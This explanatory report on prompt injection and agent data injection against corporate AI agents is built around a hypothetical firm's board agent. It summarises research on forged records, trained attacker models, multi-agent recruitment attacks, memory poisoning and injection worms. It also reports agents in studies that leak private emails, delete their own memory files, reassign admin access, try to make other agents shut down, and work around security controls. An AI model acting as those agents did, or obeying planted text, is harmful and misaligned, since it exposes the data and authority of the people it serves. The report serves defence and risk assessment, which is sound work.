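Suppose the finance director asks the board agent to send the draft acquisition paper to the address in the merger lawyer's latest email. A stranger has emailed the company secretary, and the body of that email includes text laid out like the record of a second email. This fake record names the lawyer as the sender and gives the stranger's address as the place to send papers. The agent mistakes it for the lawyer's latest email and sends the draft to the stranger. The agent was following the finance director's request, and the stranger's email contained no instructions to it.

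Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, call this agent data injection. They divide what an agent reads into instructions (*I*), trusted data (*T*) and untrusted data (*U*). The sender field that the mail system fills in is trusted, and the body of the email is untrusted. The attacker can only add text (*A*) to the untrusted part, but the model behaves as if the text were somewhere else:

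Instruction injection: model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

Agent data injection: model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

Tools usually give an agent such records in a format like JSON, which separates fields with quotation marks and brackets. Conventional software recognises only the exact punctuation, so a mail program can put a backslash before each quotation mark inside an email to show that it is ordinary text. This works less well with language models because they interpret punctuation less strictly. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 accepted false records in 41.8% of attacks when the quotation marks had backslashes, and in 38.8% when dollar signs replaced the quotation marks.

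That result comes from a test of 157 cases, in which six models had to answer simple questions about emails, calendars, comments and similar records. An attack succeeded when the model returned the attacker's data. The success rate across the models ranged from 31.3% to 43.3% on JSON records and from 33.3% to 100% on descriptions of web pages.

Choi and colleagues then tested an agent running on GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, file storage, chat, banking and travel booking. They wrote 108 data injections and compared them with the benchmark's 935 instruction injections. The instruction injections succeeded in 0.2% of attempts and the data injections in 49.1%. A second model checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 data injections, presumably because the actions did match the request.

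The contrast probably exaggerates the difference between the two methods. The 935 instruction injections come from a public benchmark, and developers have had time to train models against attacks like them, while the data injections were new. An attack could count as successful if it only made the agent give a wrong answer, so 49.1% isn't a rate of data theft. The attacker also has to know the format of the records, but can often learn it by running the same product.

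The method also worked on real products. By describing a false button in a product review, an attacker could make three browser agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, click a real button of the attacker's choice, such as "Buy Now". Claude in Chrome asked the user to approve each click but didn't show what it would click. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser resisted the attack because it gives page elements random labels that an attacker can't guess. Choi and colleagues also misled three coding agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the researchers' reports.

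### Injections in real use

Criminals seem to have made little use of these attacks so far, at least where researchers can look. In April 2026, Google published a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes in two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers looked for typical injection phrases, had a model judge the intent of each passage and checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks or attempts to promote a business, guide AI summaries or keep AI agents away. A small number were aimed at stealing data, but these were crude, and one was plainly a website owner's experiment. However, the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

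Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, reach a similar conclusion from 1.2 billion addresses in the same archive. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Site owners had written about 80% of these themselves, often to protect their content or identify AI visitors. Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. At worst, the models complied in 8% of trials. When they received the page with its structure intact, they complied in 0.2% to 1.1%.

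These surveys are weak evidence of how much danger Tarnbrook's board agent faces, because they could easily miss a careful, targeted attack. The archive contains public web pages, while an attacker interested in one company would email it or share a document with it. Both surveys also started from known phrases, but the EchoLeak email was worded to avoid sounding like an injection.

Other reports suggest that some attackers have moved beyond experiments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. Proofpoint, another security company, describes an earlier case in which the research group Unit 42 found a scam page with hidden instructions for AI systems that review advertisements. Proofpoint has also seen criminals advertise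 injection tools on underground forums, though it calls the tools experimental. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that some of these tools are offered by subscription.

None of these reports describes a confirmed theft of a company's secrets through planted text. Google still expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more for whoever controls them and attackers are using AI to reduce the cost of each attempt.

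## AI models trained to attack other AI agents

If the stranger who wants Tarnbrook's maximum bid correctly guesses which commercial model the board agent runs on, they can pay for access to the same model, connect it to an imitation mailbox and invented deal files, and have an AI attack it. The attacking AI writes a hidden paragraph, runs the imitation agent and reads the record of its actions. If the agent ignored the paragraph, the attacking AI writes a different one. The stranger emails the company secretary only after a version has worked, so Tarnbrook never sees the failed attempts.

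In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack based on how the target or its defence responds. People can do this by hand, but an AI system can do it thousands of times, and researchers can train it to improve with practice.

### Why tests with fixed attacks mislead

A defence that performs well in its original tests can fail when attackers adapt to it. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developer forbids. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve. Once the attackers adapted, their success rates exceeded 90% against most of the twelve. The defences that failed included one that marks untrusted text so that the model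 can recognise it, and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

The original tests used fixed lists of attacks, so their low attack success rates showed only that the defences stopped the attacks on those lists. SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks also raised the success rate against the defences of Google's Gemini 2.0 in 16 of 24 cases. For Gemini 2.5, Google generated attacks automatically and trained the model to ignore them.

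### What human attackers achieved

The public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues is the best available measure of how well people can attack AI agents by hand. Over three weeks, participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an injection succeeded only if it made the agent take a particular harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final reply. The published success rates are the number of successes divided by all attempts, including drafts that participants never submitted for judging.

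Claude Opus 4.5 resisted attacks best, with 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts succeeding. Participants successfully attacked it in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants don't seem to have been running out of working attacks when the competition ended.

Successful attacks also worked on other models. Dziemian and colleagues selected 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and replayed them on the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten only weak models rarely worked on strong ones. One template, which presents the agent's task as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses can therefore start with attacks that beat the strongest model.

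### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find injections against its other models before their release. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained it from GPT-5.5 using reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. This took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model.

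Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red change only what an outsider might plausibly control, which was either a single tool response or a few unprivileged files. For example, it could change one of the results of a web search, or a market report downloaded by an agent that was making slides. It couldn't alter the files that hold a user's standing instructions to the agent. GPT-Red usually saw the user's latest message and the original text it was going to replace.

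GPT-Red could also query the defender, meaning the agent under attack, a limited number of times. It wrote a draft attack to a file and called a tool that inserted the draft into the defender's task and returned the result. Sometimes the result included everything the defender had done and the probability of each token in its output. GPT-Red could then edit the draft or write a program to generate variations. In a separate test with an attacker without such training, revising an attack over successive queries worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

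The training is a form of self-play, in which the attacker and the defenders improve by competing with each other. One round works as follows:

1. The training program chooses a task, a defender, a place to insert text and a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something an outsider couldn't control. A rejected attack earns no reward.
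4. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's original task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

A defender rewarded only for resisting attacks could succeed by refusing to do anything. GPT-Red's early attacks were crude commands to ignore previous instructions. As the defenders learned to resist these, GPT-Red began using more elaborate attacks, including forged reasoning of the kind that Ye and colleagues discovered independently.

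OpenAI trained many defenders at once because an attacker facing only one tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. A model trained on those attacks would learn little about others. Training against several defenders with different strengths forced the attacker to look for the weaknesses of each. In an early run against nine defenders, attacks that beat one didn't always work on the other eight, which suggests the attacker had tailored them to individual defenders.

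### What GPT-Red achieved

OpenAI recreated the scenarios of the public competition and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's announcement of the system, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. Some of this lead came from querying the target repeatedly. GPT-5.5, which did not have GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the humans when it could write only one attack without testing it, and did much better when it could query the target.

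In a test closer to corporate data theft, GPT-Red attacked a version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that ran on GPT-5.4 mini. The test used ten data-exfiltration scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't seen in training. GPT-Red could choose which scenario to attack next and apply what it had learned from the others. Wallace and colleagues ran the test three times and compared GPT-Red with an untrained GPT-5.5. Both made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to break harder ones.

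GPT-Red also attacked an agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talked to customers, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. Its three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to make the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the real agent with a message containing false data that identified the sender as a trusted administrator. The stranger who rehearses on an imitation of Tarnbrook's board agent would use the same method, but would have to guess at many details, while GPT-Red's simulation closely matched the real system.

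OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half and on kinds of tasks left out of this training. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of these attacks, depending on the test. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded on average. None of the human attacks from the competition worked on it, though one was mistakenly graded as a success.

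The figure of less than 4% comes from a test of the model alone. OpenAI's products add other defences, so Wallace and colleagues say the test overstates how often a real attacker would succeed. But they caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, because people may find kinds of attacks that it misses. GPT-Red also had less training on images and on attacks that take several turns of a conversation.

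### Cheaper attackers

Few organisations could afford to train GPT-Red, and OpenAI keeps it for internal use. University researchers have since built attackers that cost far less.

*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) introduces PIMiner, a system that learns to attack by building a library of text files. Each file describes one attack strategy, with examples, the models and tasks it suits, and the conditions in which it fails. For a new target, one AI model chooses the most relevant files and another uses them to write an attack, which it revises over about ten queries. A third model then updates the library, even if every attack failed. Training a good attacker with reinforcement learning often takes tens of thousands of queries to the target.

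PIMiner was tested on 21 of the competition's scenarios that it hadn't practised on. It successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 61.9% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 42.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 76.2%. GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1 came from a different recreation of the same competition, so it is only roughly comparable with PIMiner's 61.9%. Still, a library of notes seems able to achieve much of what OpenAI's training run did, at least against a model from 2025.

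Newer models present a different difficulty. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures, so it can't start if every attack fails. Suppose an attacker writes *K* injections for a scenario, each with a chance *s* of succeeding. The group is useful for training only if it contains at least one success and one failure, which has the probability

P(useful group) = 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*K*</sup> − *s*<sup>*K*</sup>

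If the attacker succeeds 10% of the time, about 57% of groups of eight are useful. If it succeeds 0.01% of the time, only 0.08% are, so it learns almost nothing.

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) solved this problem with a curriculum of increasingly difficult targets. Their attacker was a small open-weight model with four billion parameters, and before training, its attacks on two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, failed every time. They trained it first against the weaker GPT-5-nano, then Luna and finally Terra. The trained attacker wrote ten injections for each of the 560 test cases in AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, coding and everyday tasks. At least one injection worked in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra.

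The attacker's success depended heavily on the sequence of models it trained against. When Yin and colleagues skipped Luna, success against Terra fell from 45.0% to 1.6%. When they trained an attacker against GPT-4o-mini and then Luna, it beat Luna in only 1.4% of cases, because attacks that worked on GPT-4o-mini were too simple to provide a starting point against the stronger model. The headline figures include the coding cases the attacker had trained on. On the shopping cases, which were new to it, the success rate against Terra was 31.7%.

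The attacker also succeeded against models it had not been trained against. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6 Luna and in 87.1% against a model protected by SecOPD, a 2026 defence designed to withstand adaptive attacks. Against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, the rate was 35.5%, rising to 82.3% after further training against that model. The retrained attacker succeeded in 73.9% of cases against the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, even though Meta had reported that this version resisted injections better. An attacker trained against one version of a model can therefore remain largely effective after the vendor updates it.

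In November 2026, Damianakis and Psounis published AutoPI, which needs no training. It works through a list of 132 ways of constructing an injection, grouped into 34 techniques. One model writes an attack of each kind, and if the attack fails, a judge model explains why and the first model tries again. Against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI's successful attacks covered 31 of the 34 techniques, compared with 22 for PIMiner and 21 for the curriculum-trained attacker. But the curriculum-trained attacker succeeded in 84.1% of scenarios, about twice as many as this version of AutoPI did with the same computing power.

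Damianakis and Psounis care about variety in attacks because developers reuse successful ones as training data. They cite an experiment in which giving a model extra training on attacks that followed two templates raised the success rate of a different family of attacks against it from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Damianakis and Psounis also provide the most encouraging result for defenders. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, none of the four adaptive attackers they tested broke more than 6.2% of scenarios (six of 97), although one of them, AutoPI, made up to 601 attempts on each. The benchmark's own fixed attack had already broken four of those six. However, Damianakis and Psounis didn't retrain the curriculum attacker against Haiku, and retraining made a large difference with Muse Spark.

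### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At the 0.5% attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup>, or about 63%. With 1,000 attempts, it is more than 99%.

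Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. An attacker may succeed repeatedly in one scenario and never in another. The results of Yin and colleagues make this effect measurable. The last column below applies the formula to the single-attempt success rate.

| Target | One attempt | Within ten attempts | Ten attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
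| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% | 86.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% | 49.5% |

Repetition helped the attacker in every case, but much less than the formula predicts. The same was true in the competition, where participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 35%. Some of the difference is because participants didn't divide their attempts evenly.

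Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. An attacking AI that learns from each failure has a better chance on its fiftieth attempt than on its first, and it can reuse any injection that works. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again.

The formula also doesn't account for detection. A company may notice some of 200 strange emails from one sender and block the rest. But it can't count the attempts an attacker makes on an imitation of its agent, so the only attack it sees may be the best of thousands. For Tarnbrook, the average rate matters less than whether its own agent's task is one of the easy scenarios, which can't be determined from a published average.

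### Results for current models

Developers publish injection results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the defender's success rate against indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query. The attacker's success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. At the new rate, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have about a 34% chance of succeeding at least once.

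OpenAI trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach and also used GPT-Red to test it, so a different attacker might do better, as has already happened with GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's average success rates for indirect attacks as 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, single attempts succeeded in 18.3% of cases against Terra and 69.6% against Luna. The benchmarks and settings differed, and Yin and colleagues had trained their attacker against both models. Still, Luna was slightly more robust than Terra in OpenAI's tests and far less robust in theirs, so a buyer relying on OpenAI's rates to choose between the two would have picked the model more vulnerable to this attacker.

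Claude models have also improved. Early in 2026, VentureBeat reported that persistent attackers got past the defences of Claude Opus 4.6 more than half the time. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, which hosted the public competition. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, says that resistance to indirect injection improved again. But training can create new weaknesses. Damianakis and Psounis cite the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports that early versions of the model learned to recognise injections in tool results but became more likely to follow instructions in text that a user pasted. At Tarnbrook, the finance director could expose the model to such instructions by pasting a paragraph from an outsider's email into a request.

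Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's safety report on Gemini 4, in which an adaptive attacker made 150 attempts on each scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood all 150 in 60% of scenarios. The figure fell to 36% when the attacker used only a technique that fakes the structure of a conversation, so the unrestricted attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

Google reported that attacks broke 40% of scenarios for Gemini after 150 attempts, while OpenAI reported that 0.21% of single queries broke Astra. If the attempts were independent, 40% after 150 attempts would correspond to about 0.34% per attempt. The tests differ too much to say which model is safer.

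### Whether defenders can stay ahead

Wallace and colleagues hope that each more robust model will help train a stronger attacker, which will then make the next model more robust. The fall from 3.77% to 0.21% supports this hope. Developers also have more computing power than outsiders, can see more of what their own models do, and can find and fix weaknesses before release. OpenAI found no loss of general ability in GPT-5.6 from this training and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

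However, outsiders can also improve their attack models, and they can train them against the finished product. Yin and colleagues published their code. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that repeating the curriculum training on their own hardware would take about 78 hours on one graphics processor, though training against commercial models would also mean paying usage fees. The developer's task is harder because the model has to resist every technique, and an attacker needs only one that works.

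Whether the remaining success rate is acceptable depends on what the agent can access. Suppose Tarnbrook expects 1,000 hostile emails during the acquisition talks and will accept a 1% chance that an attacker obtains the bid through any of them. If the attempts are independent, each email can have at most about a 0.001% chance of success. Astra's rate in OpenAI's test was about 200 times higher. Most real emails would be cruder than GPT-Red's attacks, so their average success rate would probably be lower, but one that the attacker had rehearsed on a good imitation could be much more likely to succeed.

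An attack success rate of 0.21% may well be low enough for an agent that manages a meeting-room calendar, but it is too high if the model is the only protection for the acquisition file. If a control outside the model stopped 99% of the attacks that got past the model, and the two failed independently, about 0.002% of attacks would succeed, which is still twice Tarnbrook's limit.

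## Attacks that pass from one agent to another

These figures apply to the board agent working alone, but an attacker can also reach it through the research agent, whose requests come from inside the company.

Agents in the same company usually treat each other's messages as work to do. They also hold different permissions, so an agent that can't open a file may be able to get another agent to open it. Many also share a memory, and text that one agent saves there can reach another weeks later.

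### How a weak agent recruits a stronger one

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support requests and other internal work. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an attacker could make ServiceNow's AI agents recruit one another. By default, agents in the same channel belonged to the same team and could find each other.

Costello set up an account that could file support tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. He used it to file a ticket and planted instructions in the description for any agent reading it to copy a restricted ticket's contents into this one. An administrator then asked a harmless agent to categorise the ticket. That agent could only read and summarise tickets, so the software passed the extra work to a second agent that could change records. The second agent ran with the administrator's permissions and copied the restricted text where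 Costello's account could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) quotes Costello saying that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow told him it was intended and clarified its documentation. The attack works only if the agents can act without a person's approval. Costello's employer, AppOmni, also sells a product that monitors agents. Still, the example shows how planted text can make agents act with the permissions of whoever starts the task.

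### OMNI-LEAK

Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, measured how often an attack of this kind succeeds. Their system has an orchestrator, which receives the user's question and divides up the work, and two agents that report to it. One queries a database and the other sends emails. The database has a public table of employees and their departments, and a private table of their US social security numbers. The database agent can read the private table only when the person asking has permission, so an attacker without permission gains nothing by questioning the system. The attacker has to wait for someone else to use it:

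1. The attacker puts planted text in a department name in the public table.
2. An employee who has permission asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent reads the planted text while looking for the answer.
3. The database agent follows the text and fetches the social security numbers, which the employee's permission allows it to do.
4. It returns the numbers to the orchestrator, along with an instruction to email them.
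5. The orchestrator passes the instruction to the email agent, which sends the numbers to the attacker.

No agent exceeds its permissions at any step. Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each in one version for an attacker who knows the database's layout and another for an attacker who doesn't. They ran each version ten times with every combination of five ordinary questions and three database sizes, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. They counted an attack as successful only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address. The table shows how many questions users had to ask, on average, for one attack to succeed on the medium-sized database.

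| Model | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker doesn't know the layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 | 34 |
| o4-mini | no successes | no successes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no successes | no successes |

On the smallest database, o4-mini failed once in 500 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 withstood every attack in this system, where the attacks tried to send the data out by email. When Naik and colleagues removed the email agent and had the attacks copy the numbers into the public table instead, attackers who knew the layout succeeded on about one in ten questions. The researchers suspect that Sonnet 4 recognised the email attacks more easily because its training had covered phishing emails.

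A strong orchestrator did little to protect weaker agents. With Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini in the other roles, an attack succeeded once every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted text, so Sonnet 4 received a request with no direct sign of malice. With the roles reversed, most tests produced no successful attacks, and the worst produced one in 84 questions. This suggests a company should use its most robust model for the agent that reads outsiders' text, even if that agent's job seems minor.

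All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones resist injection better. All five questions also concerned departments, where the text was planted, so attacks would succeed less often on a system that answers questions about many subjects. Still, Naik and colleagues calculate that one success in 500 questions could expose a 100-person company's data within five days if each person asks roughly one relevant question a day.

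### Agents of Chaos

The agents in OMNI-LEAK had narrow jobs. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents much wider access and invited 20 AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run commands freely and rewrite their own instructions. Each agent had an owner, but most of the attackers had no authority over it, and some impersonated the owner.

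One researcher pressed an agent called Ash for a list of recent emails, citing an urgent technical problem. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, and then the full text of nine emails unrelated to the researcher. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a social security number contained in an email. When asked for the whole email, Jarvis supplied it, including the social security number, bank account and medical details. Both agents ran on Kimi K2.5.

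Impersonation worked when the attacker changed channels. A researcher used the display name of Ash's owner, but Ash noticed that the underlying account was different and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. There Ash accepted the display name as proof of identity, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and reassigned administrative access.

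In one attack, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added harmful rules disguised as customs for invented holidays. Ash followed them, removing people from the server and trying to make other agents shut down. It also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being asked. This may have given the researcher a way to control Jarvis too.

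Many attempted attacks failed. One researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system update containing encoded instructions for other agents. The agent decoded the text, identified it as attempted data theft and refused. It also refused when the researcher put the instructions in an image or surrounded requests with fake signs of authority. Attempts to make agents forge an email's sender or alter stored emails also failed. The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. However, they confirmed their judgment by asking the account that the email said was stolen.

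Communication between agents also helped the defence. Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, but Mira complied. When Doug later read Mira's summary of its work, it warned Mira that the request looked like manipulation, and Mira agreed to refuse such requests in future.

Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of what can go wrong, so their study gives no failure rates. Their agents also had far more freedom than a careful company would allow. But many of the successful attacks required little technical skill, only a plausible story and some persistence. Agents can also create risks when nobody is attacking them. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026) reports that agents given ordinary office tasks sometimes worked around security controls together.

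### Poisoned memory

The constitution could influence Ash in later conversations because Ash had saved the link. Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile text in what an agent remembers between sessions. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes the process with two equations, given here for session *t* and the one after it:

*M<sub>t</sub>* = *U*(*M*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *τ<sub>t</sub>*)

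*c*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *ρ*(*M<sub>t</sub>*, *x*<sub>*t*+1</sub>)

After each session, software updates the agent's memory from a record of that session. When the user makes the next request, retrieval software selects memories to put into the context window. If the agent reads a hostile document, the document becomes part of the session record. Its contents can then enter the memory and return to the context window in a later session, even if nobody opens the document again.

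If several agents share the memory, the later session may belong to a different agent. Suppose Tarnbrook's research agent reads a document that falsely says the company's merger lawyers have a new email address, and saves the address to shared memory. A month later, the board agent looks up the address and sends a draft meant for the lawyers to a stranger. Checking the board agent's incoming email wouldn't prevent this. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) also describes attacks in which a malicious agent writes false memories directly, either from the start or after behaving normally for a long time.

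*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection did not cover attacks through memory. *SMSR* (2026) cites a success rate of about 98% for MINJA, an attack in which one user of a shared agent plants memories that affect other users.

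That figure applies more to a dishonest employee than to an outsider. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier studies for assuming that the attacker can reach the memory or the agent directly. It adds that one attack through outside content worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent.

Researchers have also poisoned the memories of commercial products. Brodt and colleagues list a September 2024 demonstration in which a web page planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it keep sending out the user's data. In another demonstration a month later, the planted memory made ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new commands from the internet. These attacks affected one user's assistant at a time. The evidence that poison can spread through a memory shared by several users or agents comes from laboratory tests.

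### Injections that spread by themselves

An injection can spread without further help from the attacker if it makes each agent copy it into something another agent will read. Morris II, which researchers demonstrated in March 2024, made email assistants include the injection in outgoing emails. Later that year, Prompt Infection spread between agents within one system. AgentHopper, from December 2025, spread among coding agents through shared code. *AgentWorm* (2026) and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extended this work to platforms where many agents operate.

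These are all demonstrations by researchers, and none is evidence of a criminal outbreak. The fake system update in Agents of Chaos was also meant to spread this way, but the agent refused to publish it.

A simple calculation shows when an outbreak could grow. If each compromised agent sends the text to *k* others, and each recipient has a probability *p* of following it and passing it on, the average number of newly compromised agents is

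*R* = *k* × *p*

The outbreak grows at first if *R* is greater than 1. This requires *p* to be above 0.2% if each agent can message 500 others, or above 50% if each can message only two. The formula assumes that the attack succeeds or fails independently on each recipient, but a company may run all its agents on the same model. Text that works on one agent is then likely to work on many, and text that fails on one may fail on all.

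Good results for single agents may not carry over to a large network. Microsoft Research found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to injections in a simulated marketplace. *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), also from Microsoft Research, describes a larger network in which even GPT-5 struggled and single malicious messages spread between agents. The experiments used different models, so network size may not explain the whole difference.

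### Agents that belong to other companies

Tarnbrook can choose its own agents' models, read their instructions and inspect their logs, but it can't do any of this with an agent that belongs to a supplier, customer or rival. Such an agent may also work against Tarnbrook's interests even if no one has compromised it. For example, a supplier's agent may try to learn Tarnbrook's budget because the supplier told it to get a good price. A rival's agent could pose as an interested customer and ask about products in development.

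Companies can connect such agents through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that reached version 1.0 in March 2026, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. Each agent publishes a card with its name, provider, skills and address. The provider can sign the card cryptographically, and the other company's software can check the signature with the provider's public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the card since the provider signed it.

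*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that a valid signature on an agent card establishes who signed it and that its contents are intact, but doesn't prove that the agent is safe or reliable. The protocol doesn't reveal the agent's intentions either, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents cooperate without sharing their internal plans. The card itself can be dangerous, since its description may go into another agent's context window. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrated an attack that put hostile instructions in a card, and a signature wouldn't make those instructions harmless.

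Unlike a planted document, a malicious agent can also adapt during a conversation. Unit 42 connected a financial assistant to a malicious research assistant through A2A. When the user asked for market news, the research assistant replied with a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions. The financial assistant's answers gradually disclosed its system prompt, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In a second test, the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user hadn't ordered. An ordinary user would probably have seen only the news summary at the end.

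*When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Underhill, 2025) reported the technique in November 2025. Unit 42 hadn't seen criminals use it and found no flaw in A2A itself. The weakness was the financial assistant's trust in the agent it had consulted. Signed cards would stop others from posing as a known supplier, but they wouldn't stop the supplier's real agent from asking the same questions.

### A supplier's agent asks about the budget

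Suppose Tarnbrook adds a purchasing agent that negotiates with suppliers' agents and can ask the board agent for budget limits. Tarnbrook needs a year's supply of solvent and is willing to pay up to $4.2 million. The supplier would accept as little as $3.4 million. Neither side knows the other's limit.

1. The purchasing agent checks the card of the supplier's agent. The signature is valid, and the agent does belong to the supplier.
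2. The supplier's agent asks for $4 million and offers a discount if Tarnbrook can commit to a larger volume.
3. The purchasing agent asks the board agent how much it can spend and how much solvent Tarnbrook will need.
4. The board agent searches the forecasts and deal files. It replies that the limit is $4.2 million and that demand may double after the acquisition in the autumn.
5. The supplier's agent asks why demand might change. The purchasing agent now has the reason in its context window and includes it in the answer, along with the limit.

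Tarnbrook could lose up to $800,000 on the solvent, the difference between its limit and the lowest price the supplier would accept. It has also revealed the acquisition to an outsider. A filter for hostile instructions would probably find nothing, because every message was an ordinary business question.

The board agent could instead say only whether a proposed price is within the limit. That would keep the acquisition out of the conversation, but repeated questions could still reveal the limit. If the supplier knows that the limit is between $3 million and $5 million, and the purchasing agent passes on each answer, every question can halve the range, so seven questions would narrow it to about $16,000.

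The finance director would be safer giving the purchasing agent a ceiling for this negotiation, say $3.6 million, and removing its access to the board agent. A person would have to approve any higher price. The supplier's agent might still learn the $3.6 million ceiling, but it couldn't get the real limit or the acquisition plans from an agent that had never received them.

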